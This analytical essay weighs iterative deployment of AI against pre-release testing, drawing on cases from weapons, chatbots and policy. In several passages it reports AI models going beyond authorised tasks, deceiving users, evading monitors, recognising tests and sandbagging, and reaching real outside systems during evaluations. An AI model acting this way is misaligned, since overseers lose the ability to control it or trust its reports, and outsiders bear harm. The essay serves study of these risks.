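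OpenAI paused access. Staff built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can halt it until the user has checked. When they replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later, on 20 July, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

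The replay is fair evidence that the repairs worked on known problems, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the situations came from the period that had prompted the repairs. Some of the low severity was also luck. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, and the attempt failed only because the command timed out.

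OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since no fixed set of evaluations can cover every behaviour. But a critic could argue that the model needed longer tests before anyone used it.

The critic has a good case, because OpenAI designed the model to run for a long time and so knew that condition in advance. The company writes that tests meant for shorter tasks may miss such failures, and that an evaluation should match the length of real work. Running more short tests would not have helped much. A thousand ten-minute tests add up to about a week of running, but none of them can show a failure that takes an hour to develop. The GitHub posting happened during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI did find that fault through testing, though the test failed to contain the model.

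OpenAI can answer that long tests are slow, and hard to design because testers have to decide which obstacles and temptations to include. Earlier models had given up when they met obstacles, so testers had little reason to include many. The staff's real work supplied a variety of obstacles that testers would have struggled to invent.

Each side is probably right about part of the problem. OpenAI could have run tests lasting several hours in a well-sealed environment, and these would probably have revealed the model's persistence. Tests lasting days or weeks on realistic projects were closer to impractical, and a small monitored trial was a sensible substitute. OpenAI does not say how long its earlier tests ran, so it is hard to know how much testing it skipped.

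The episode is much stronger evidence for monitored trials by employees than for release to the public. Even the trials affected outsiders. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That did no obvious harm, but the breach of Hugging Face, which also came from a model test inside OpenAI that summer, was more serious. Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training.

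### A model that tests stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and the other about reporting what it had done.

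OpenAI had commercial reasons to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had been releasing models very quickly and that people expected this one to be much better at working without help. OpenAI still cancelled the launch because of poor results on deception, seventeen months after it had let good user ratings outweigh its testers' doubts in April 2025.

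That spring, staff had seen the long-running model go beyond authorised tasks too. It is plausible but unproven that the evaluations OpenAI built from those incidents helped it to catch GPT-6.1 Astra. If they did, limited use by employees alone taught the company something that later protected the public, which would be a good result for iterative deployment.

Nobody can know how much harm the model would have done, or whether the tests were too strict. The model could be stopped only because it misbehaved while staff were testing it.

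### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse, if it works out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Or it may hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In all these cases, the test doesn't measure how the model will behave for users.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed natural or planned. A record's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test. The main measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real use, with ties counting as half:

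AUROC = P(test scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal).

The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The models were answering direct questions, so the scores measure their ability to recognize tests, but not how often a model tries to identify tests unprompted or acts on its conclusions.

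The evidence is less clear on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a distinction between tests and real use in the internal activity of all six models it examined, but a model can represent this distinction without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which form of awareness they measured.

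Signs that a model recognises a test can be enough to make the results nearly worthless. In January 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo drew little evidence from the results, according to a passage from Anthropic's safety report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

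Fewer remarks from a model about being tested are not necessarily an improvement. Apollo found such remarks in 16 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 percent from a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reports. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may just have written about them less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. It could also underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to, though this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

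This gives OpenAI one of its better arguments for learning from use. An obvious test can't show how a model behaves when it believes its actions are real, which is the behavior that matters. But testers know that behavior can depend on this belief, so the resulting faults belong in the too-costly class. They become easier to find if testers can make a test look like real use with little effort.

### Tests built from real use

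OpenAI's earlier tests of this kind used real conversations, but it chose hard ones in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use. In December 2025 Marcus Williams and two colleagues at the company published work on a more representative method. That method developed into the simulations in which a new model rewrites the last answer of an ordinary conversation.

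Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared the method with the hard prompts and with a simple assumption that each kind of bad behaviour would stay as common as with the previous model.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a behaviour would become more or less common, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts in 7 |
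| How common each behaviour would be with GPT-5.4 | Simulation beat the "no change" assumption in 11 of 20 categories |
| The same, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Simulation beat the "no change" assumption in 8 of 11 categories |

Simulation was therefore good at detecting large changes, but across all 20 categories it scored no better on average than the "no change" assumption.

Extremist content is a typical example. Its real rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Neither model failed on any of the hard prompts, so those tests did not reveal the increase. The simulation correctly predicted a rise, but only to 1.3. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and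 colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to remove.

For agents, the simulation is only as good as its imitation of the tools they use. Williams and colleagues tested the imitation by asking another model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. At first, the simulated session passed for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent after they gave the imitating model aids that included the original session, the matching code and examples of past responses. If the judging model had been guessing, the rate would have been about 50 percent. OpenAI later ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

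The method is attractive mainly because models rarely recognize the simulations as tests, but OpenAI's best figures on this come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. Li and colleagues had models continue conversations begun by other companies' models, and found that the original model's style affected the scores even after they replaced the last nine messages. Which model had begun the conversation explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation. The researchers recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family, and a lab has plenty of those.

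Outside evaluators usually don't have private conversations to work with, because OpenAI and other labs cannot share them. Williams and colleagues tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Choosing the better of two models from the WildChat predictions gave the right answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

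A simulation also covers only the kinds of requests people have already made. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. It would probably have missed the long-running model's failures, because earlier models gave up at the obstacles that this one kept trying to pass. The method makes many ordinary faults easy to test for, but surprises from new abilities and new uses remain the most likely to be unforeseeable.

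### Whether every fault looks testable afterwards

Once investigators know what caused a fault, anyone can name the test that would have found it. Before release, that test was one of thousands that somebody might have proposed, and no company can run them all. A critic who reasons backwards from each failure would blame every fault on a skipped test and hold developers to an impossible standard.

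It is fairer to classify a fault by what people had planned or written down before release. By that rule, the GPT-4o fault is fairly clearly a case of skipped testing, because testers objected before the launch and OpenAI's own rules already discouraged the behaviour. It is less certain that the long-running model should have been tested for longer. Its designers intended long runs, but OpenAI mentions no earlier warning about what might happen during them.

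Even a recorded warning may not mean much if testers complain about most updates. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one update in ten has a serious fault. Testers say that nine in ten of the faulty updates feel slightly off, but they also say it about four in ten of the sound ones. The chance that an update they dislike is faulty is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.2.

If one in five updates that testers dislike has a serious fault, cancelling them all would stop four sound updates for each faulty one. That risk still easily justifies spending a few days to find out what the testers noticed. OpenAI had reason to doubt a vague warning in April 2025, but it made a mistake by launching the update before it had worked out what the warning meant.

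Recording predictions in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, also guards against hindsight. Williams and colleagues revised those forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their own method.

The researchers have weaker evidence for their claim about calculator hacking. They say that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out, but they checked this in retrospect and describe the result as limited evidence. Their audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, so they could not use that release to test whether the simulations would have caught one.

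## Risks to users and to people who never agreed to take part

Developers who rely on use to reveal faults expose people to those faults. Medical researchers who test an unproven treatment must follow rules that protect their subjects. Several philosophers of engineering argue that a company or army that releases an unproven technology is also experimenting on people and should accept similar rules.

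### Technology as a social experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, a philosopher and an engineer, made this argument in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They wanted engineers to obtain informed consent from the people a project affects, as doctors do. Where engineers can't identify those people individually, Martin and Schinzinger would accept consent from a group that represents them, provided the engineers publish the information a rational person would need, in terms people can understand.

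In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015) also treats new technology as an experiment but thinks informed consent is the wrong test. If everyone affected had to agree, a single person could veto a technology that would help millions. Asking a representative group has the same problem if the group must be unanimous, and a majority vote is not really consent. The information that consent requires may also not exist yet for a new technology.

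Van de Poel replaces consent with 16 conditions he adapted from the codes that govern medical research. Several limit harm by requiring developers to first use every other reasonable way to learn about the risks, then monitor the technology, expand its use gradually and be able to stop. Others protect the people exposed, who should be informed, have a say and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should also approve the experiment, vulnerable people should get extra protection, the risks and benefits should be shared fairly, and someone should reverse any harm or compensate for it.

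Van de Poel still accepts learning from use. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it is hard to change. He proposes introducing the technology gradually and watching what happens, which is close to OpenAI's account of iterative deployment. But his first condition forbids leaving a fault for users to find if a reasonable test would have revealed it, and the flattering update to GPT-4o fails that condition.

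Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, describes Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between experiments and non-experimental observations. It also reports Peter Kroes's argument that control, as scientists understand it, loses its usual meaning in society at large. This is a fair objection to calling every product launch an experiment, but it applies less to iterative deployment, because the labs release models partly to learn from them. When OpenAI gave two versions of GPT-4o to different users and compared their reactions, it was running an experiment in the ordinary sense.

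### Who has which protection

Consent, knowledge of the risk, and the ability to withdraw can each help make a risk acceptable. Someone may know about a risk without having agreed to it, or agree to it without being able to withdraw later. People exposed to military software and those exposed to AI models have different combinations of these protections.

| | Soldier who operates a weapon | Chatbot user | Bystander |
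|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually agreed to serve, but not to use this version | Accepted the terms of use, probably unread | None |
| Knowledge of the risk | Whatever commanders pass on | General warnings and published safety reports | Usually none |
| Ability to withdraw | No, except by leaving the service | Yes, unless an employer requires the tool or the user has come to depend on it | Rarely, because other people decide to use the system |
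| Share in the benefit | Yes, if the weapon works | Yes | Sometimes, indirectly |
| Compensation | Fixed payments for injury or death, but little right to sue | Can sue, but must prove that the chatbot caused the harm | Can sue, but may not know who or what caused the harm |

Soldiers have the least freedom to withdraw but the most dependable compensation. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred American service members from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service. Families receive payments without having to prove fault, but the weapon's developer does not pay more if it was careless. Elected politicians also authorise weapons programmes, which gives soldiers a protection that the table omits, whereas no legislature had to approve ChatGPT.

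Chatbot users can withdraw more freely than soldiers, which is the best reason for letting labs learn from willing adults. But users who agree to the terms of use still don't know about faults the company hasn't found. Bystanders, like soldiers, can rarely withdraw, and they have the weakest position in every other row of the table. A developer therefore needs the strongest evidence of safety where a failure would mostly hurt bystanders.

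### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The failure at Dhahran in 1991 hurt soldiers whom a Patriot battery was supposed to protect. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missiles killed aircrew on their own side. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

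In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the first case. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery was also missing some communications equipment, so its crew knew little about the other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming at them, and fired.

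Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Army then changed its procedure and batteries began keeping their launchers on standby, so they could not fire without a further human step. Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer had not ordered anyone to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. System safety engineers rank procedures as the weakest remedy, and this one depended on every officer understanding exactly what making the launchers ready would do.

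In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, partly defended the Patriot system. Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With so many encounters, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone, and no practical test programme could have rehearsed that many.

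But the board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, later wrote that operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. So although part of the failure came to light only during the war, the Army already knew about the general weakness and fielded the system without correcting it.

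The dead airmen had volunteered for dangerous service, and they benefited from the Patriots that were protecting coalition bases from missiles. But they did not operate the Patriot and could not opt out of flying past it. A British crew had even less influence than an American one over a system that the US Army owned and repaired.

### A chatbot and a teenager's death

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch before a rival product from Google.

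OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, he had been at risk before he began using it, and he had broken the terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. More suits have followed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco court in late 2026, where the question of whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still unsettled. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company separately in October.

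A court will have to decide what caused Adam's death. But even if everything in OpenAI's reply is true, it relies on a weak kind of consent. A boy who ignores the age limit has not weighed the risks, and his parents never agreed to anything. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Users could hardly have learned this from the terms of use, but the company could have tested for it by simulating long conversations. The freedom to stop using the chatbot also protects a user much less if the alleged harm includes growing dependence on it.

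ChatGPT has many vulnerable users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them may get help from ChatGPT that they would not get elsewhere, so excluding them all could also do harm. Van de Poel's condition allows a company to include vulnerable people if it gives them extra protection. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after Adam's death.

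People who never use the chatbot have a harder legal case. A woman sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court accepts that argument, none of the protections in the table will cover people in her position.

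### Sexualised images made with Grok

In the Raines' case, OpenAI and the family disagree about whether the product failed. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed bystanders by doing what its users asked. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began telling Grok to edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

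Two organisations estimated the number of images:

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days | 9 days |
| All images that Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Sexualised images | About 3 million, of men, women or children | At least 1.8 million, of women |

The Center, a campaign group, also estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 23,000 of the sexualised images appeared to show children. That estimate rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Neither organisation could tell how many of the people shown were real and had not consented, so their counts show the scale of the problem but not the number of victims.

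From 9 January X let only paying customers use the image function in replies, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person did not consent. In the first round, Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests.

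The women in the photographs had none of the five protections. A woman could delete her pictures from X, but anyone with a copy could upload it again. Posting a holiday photograph also does not mean agreeing to every picture a machine might make from it. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a similar "consent gap" in training data, where people can agree to let a company train a model on their data but cannot meaningfully agree to all the outputs this might make possible.

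The Grok case also shows why user satisfaction is poor evidence of safety. The people who requested the images got what they wanted, so ratings and usage figures would have looked good. The victims noticed because Grok posted the images in public. If users had made the images privately, most victims would never have known, and the company would have received far fewer complaints.

xAI did not need millions of victims to discover this use. In August 2025 a reporter at *The Verge* found that the "spicy" setting of Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. Staff could have asked Grok to undress a hundred photographs of consenting adults and counted the refusals. This was a skipped test, and people outside the company bore almost all of the harm.

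### Tests that reach outsiders

Better testing before release would have protected the women in those photographs. But testing can also put outsiders at risk, especially if the model can act on the internet. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes several cases from evaluations and staff use. Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites and submitted forms it should not have submitted. Federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

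In one of them, a Claude model was inventing and doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They replied that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to the police.

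Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic looked for further cases in about 481 million records and found none as serious. In a separate test, which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected to the internet, Claude went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

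Outsiders could do little to protect themselves. CyberScoop reported that two of the first three organisations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed until Anthropic, which had searched its own records, contacted them. Until then, they could not object to the test or ask for compensation, so any protection depended on Anthropic's willingness to look for intrusions and report them.

CyberScoop also reported that one model noticed signs that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation and carried on. The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

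Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, so engineers will need good imitations of websites. That is a reasonable trade, because testers can keep improving an imitation until it is realistic enough, but they can't ask every website for permission.

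In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the Philadelphia tip among many alleged cases of AI agents acting outside human control. The groups are asking the court to restrain the companies, not to award money to the organisations affected.

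### Three economic models

Van de Poel asks what developers owe the people they expose to risk, while economists have asked how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. The economists' answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people learn of the harm and whether they can undo it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour a slow start. In their model, nobody knows at first whether the technology can cause a disaster, but society learns more as time passes. A simple formula shows how such learning works. Suppose the chance that the technology is dangerous is *q*, and that a dangerous one causes disasters at an average rate of λ a year. If *t* years pass without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

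*q*e^(−λ*t*) / (1 − *q* + *q*e^(−λ*t*)).

If *q* is 20 percent and λ is one disaster every two years, the chance falls to about 8 percent after two years without a disaster and 3 percent after four. It therefore makes sense to adopt the technology in a few sectors first and speed up as confidence grows. Waiting is especially valuable if a sector may be unable to give up the technology after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

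This argument's weak point is its assumption that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that people learn about the harm by using the technology. If so, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and knowledge of the harm sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans's case is stronger if society can reverse course after learning of the harm.

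An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion of benefits a year for eleven years if everyone used it, but has a 30 percent chance of also doing $30 billion of harm a year. After one year society finds out whether it is harmful and, if so, withdraws it. On average, full use is worth $1 billion in the first year (10 − 0.3 × 30) and $70 billion over the next ten (0.7 × 100), for a total of $71 billion. If the harm from the first year's use continues for the next ten years despite withdrawal, it reduces the total by $90 billion on average (0.3 × 300), to −$19 billion.

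| Expected value, in billions of dollars | Wait a year | Release to everyone | Test on 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn without using it, and the harm stops on withdrawal | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| People learn without using it, but the harm continues | 70 | −19 | 69 |
| People learn only from use, and the harm stops on withdrawal | 64 | 71 | 70 |
| People learn only from use, but the harm continues | 62 | −19 | 69 |

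Waiting is best in the second row, which is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, and immediate release is best in the third, which is close to Gans's. But a small test comes within about $1 billion of the best choice in every row, provided it reveals the harm as reliably as full release would.

The third model deals with small tests. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. If testing is cheap, however, requiring tests and also making developers liable for harm to others comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the damage.

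The model separates users from third parties in its arithmetic. In the version that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles published in 2026 under the same title, a household's expected well-being in a given period is

*y* + (*u* − E[*i*²] − *p*) × *I* − E[*e*²].

Here *y* is the household's income, *u* is the value of using the AI, *p* is its price, and *i*² is the harm it does to its user. *I* is 1 if the household buys the AI and 0 if it doesn't. The last term, *e*², is the harm from other people's use, which grows with the number of users. The terms in brackets don't apply to a household that doesn't buy the AI, but it still suffers *e*².

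The 2026 version no longer relies on liability, because developers may disagree with the rest of society about the risk. Suppose a product would earn its developer $50 million, and society expects it to do $100 million of harm to others. If the developer expects only $10 million of harm, it will release the product even though it would have to pay for all the damage. A regulator could deter that developer by charging it ten times the damage, but the same rule would make a developer with realistic expectations abandon useful products. The regulator can't see what each developer believes, so it can't set the right charge.

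Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend approval in two stages. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release the AI or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the AI. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone having to know what the developer believes. It requires a regulator that judges the risk well and can enforce a withdrawal, and no regulator can enforce one after a company has published the AI's weights.

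A trial's size also affects whether it reveals a harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with μ users has a probability of (μ/κ)^α of revealing the harm, where κ is the number of users that would reveal it for certain and α is less than 1. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of revealing the harm, and one with 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. Some harms, such as political polarisation, may appear only when nearly everyone uses the technology. Small trials would reveal little about these harms, and the choice would again be between the speed Gans favours and the caution Acemoglu and Lensman favour.

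Gans's assumption that society can reverse course is also questionable. In a Business & Finance column, he cites leaded petrol, which improved engines but poisoned people. Workers died making the additive in 1924, but the United States did not complete its ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. People learned of the harm from use, as his model assumes, but took decades to act because cars, refineries and profits had come to depend on the product. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and AI may become similarly hard to reverse as companies rebuild their work around it.

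All three models also add up everyone's gains and losses, whether or not those people agreed to take part. In the example, if the technology is harmful and the damage lasts, the 1 percent trial does about $3 billion of harm, some of it to people outside the trial. The rest of society is far better off for having found out and could easily afford to compensate the people harmed, but the models don't require it to.

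### What it costs to withhold a model

The labs reply that holding a model back also hurts people, even if nobody can name them. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman accepts that the risks are real but argues that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". In the third row of the table, a year's delay costs $7 billion, mostly because people go without something useful. The first users are also the first to benefit, so they are not simply test subjects.

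This is a serious argument, and it applies to weapons too. Without the Patriots, coalition troops in 2003 would have had little protection from the nine missiles aimed near them. Chatbots may also help some of the people most at risk from them. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave a therapy chatbot to people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, those with depression reported an average drop in symptoms of 51 percent.

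But the Dartmouth researchers obtained consent from 210 adults, gave the chatbot to about half of them and had staff watch the conversations, ready to step in. They showed that people can gain from an experimental chatbot while having nearly all the protections that van de Poel recommends. The cost of withholding is a reason to begin such trials early, but hardly to skip them, since a small trial in the table gives up only about $1 billion compared with immediate release.

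The labs' reply is also much stronger when the people at risk are the ones who benefit. An adult who finds a chatbot useful can reasonably accept some mistakes, but the women in the photographs gained nothing from Grok's usefulness to its users. A society that wants the benefits of early release could at least compensate those harmed by it.

Lawsuits are an unreliable way to do that. The cause of the harm is hard to prove, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, leaving it no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that point. The article suggests punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation for the victims' losses. Insurance may not cover the harm either, since Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

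The US vaccine injury program is another precedent. Since 1988 it has compensated people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. A tax of 75 cents on each dose, for each disease it prevents, pays for the program, so everyone who benefits from vaccination helps the few people it injures. A small charge on the use of AI models could pay for a similar fund, which would help bystanders as well as users. This fund would be harder to run, because the vaccine program relies on an official list of known injuries and the time in which each one should appear. Nobody has such a list for AI, and a victim of fraud may never find out that a model wrote the message.

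## Frontier models in military service

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its forces should have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. AI companies release those models partly to find out what is wrong with them, so a military that adopts a model in its first month also takes on faults that nobody has found yet. Some of the people those faults put at risk live in countries the United States is bombing, and they have even less protection than the women in Grok's pictures.

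### Orders to move faster

The policy began with ordinary software. In the Department of Defense's short memo *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all software development, for both office systems and weapons. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that teams on this pathway must develop software in repeated cycles. Hegseth also made two flexible types of commercial contract the default and barred the services from restricting them more than the law requires. He argued that slow software purchasing harms troops and that systems must evolve faster than enemies can adapt, but he did not mention testing.

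Hegseth did mention testing in his AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued the following January. He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". He more likely meant that testing rules are among the obstacles, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but the wording could also mean that officials should remove obstacles to testing. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. It can't waive the law on operational tests of major weapons, but most of the tests that might apply to a commercial chatbot probably come from policy, which the board can waive.

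The strategy makes the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying models. It also commits the Pentagon to a military form of iterative deployment, "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try AI tools, give feedback within days, and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no estimate of either.

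### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The number of AI users in the department grew from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By the end of August the service had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, and the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT and Grok, Fortune (2026) reported.

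Most of these people probably use it lightly. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* gives job descriptions and reports to Congress as typical tasks, and describes the June figure as daily users. But CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) counted 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That is about 44 prompts each in more than five months, far too few for all of them to be daily users.

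The 30-day target may also be hard to meet. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that its chatbot was joining the service (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), but troops didn't get access until more than six months later. Later models from the same company should arrive faster, since the connections and contracts will already exist.

### The case for speed

Hegseth is right that the usual way of buying weapons has served troops badly. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that since 1990 the Pentagon's costliest programmes had wasted billions of dollars and often failed to deliver anything usable. If an operational test of an AI model took a year, the lab would replace the model before the test ended. An enemy may not wait for the test to end, as Ukraine's drone makers have learned.

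Holding back a new model also has risks. Staff keep using the old one, with any faults the new one corrects, or they may turn to public chatbots on their own phones.

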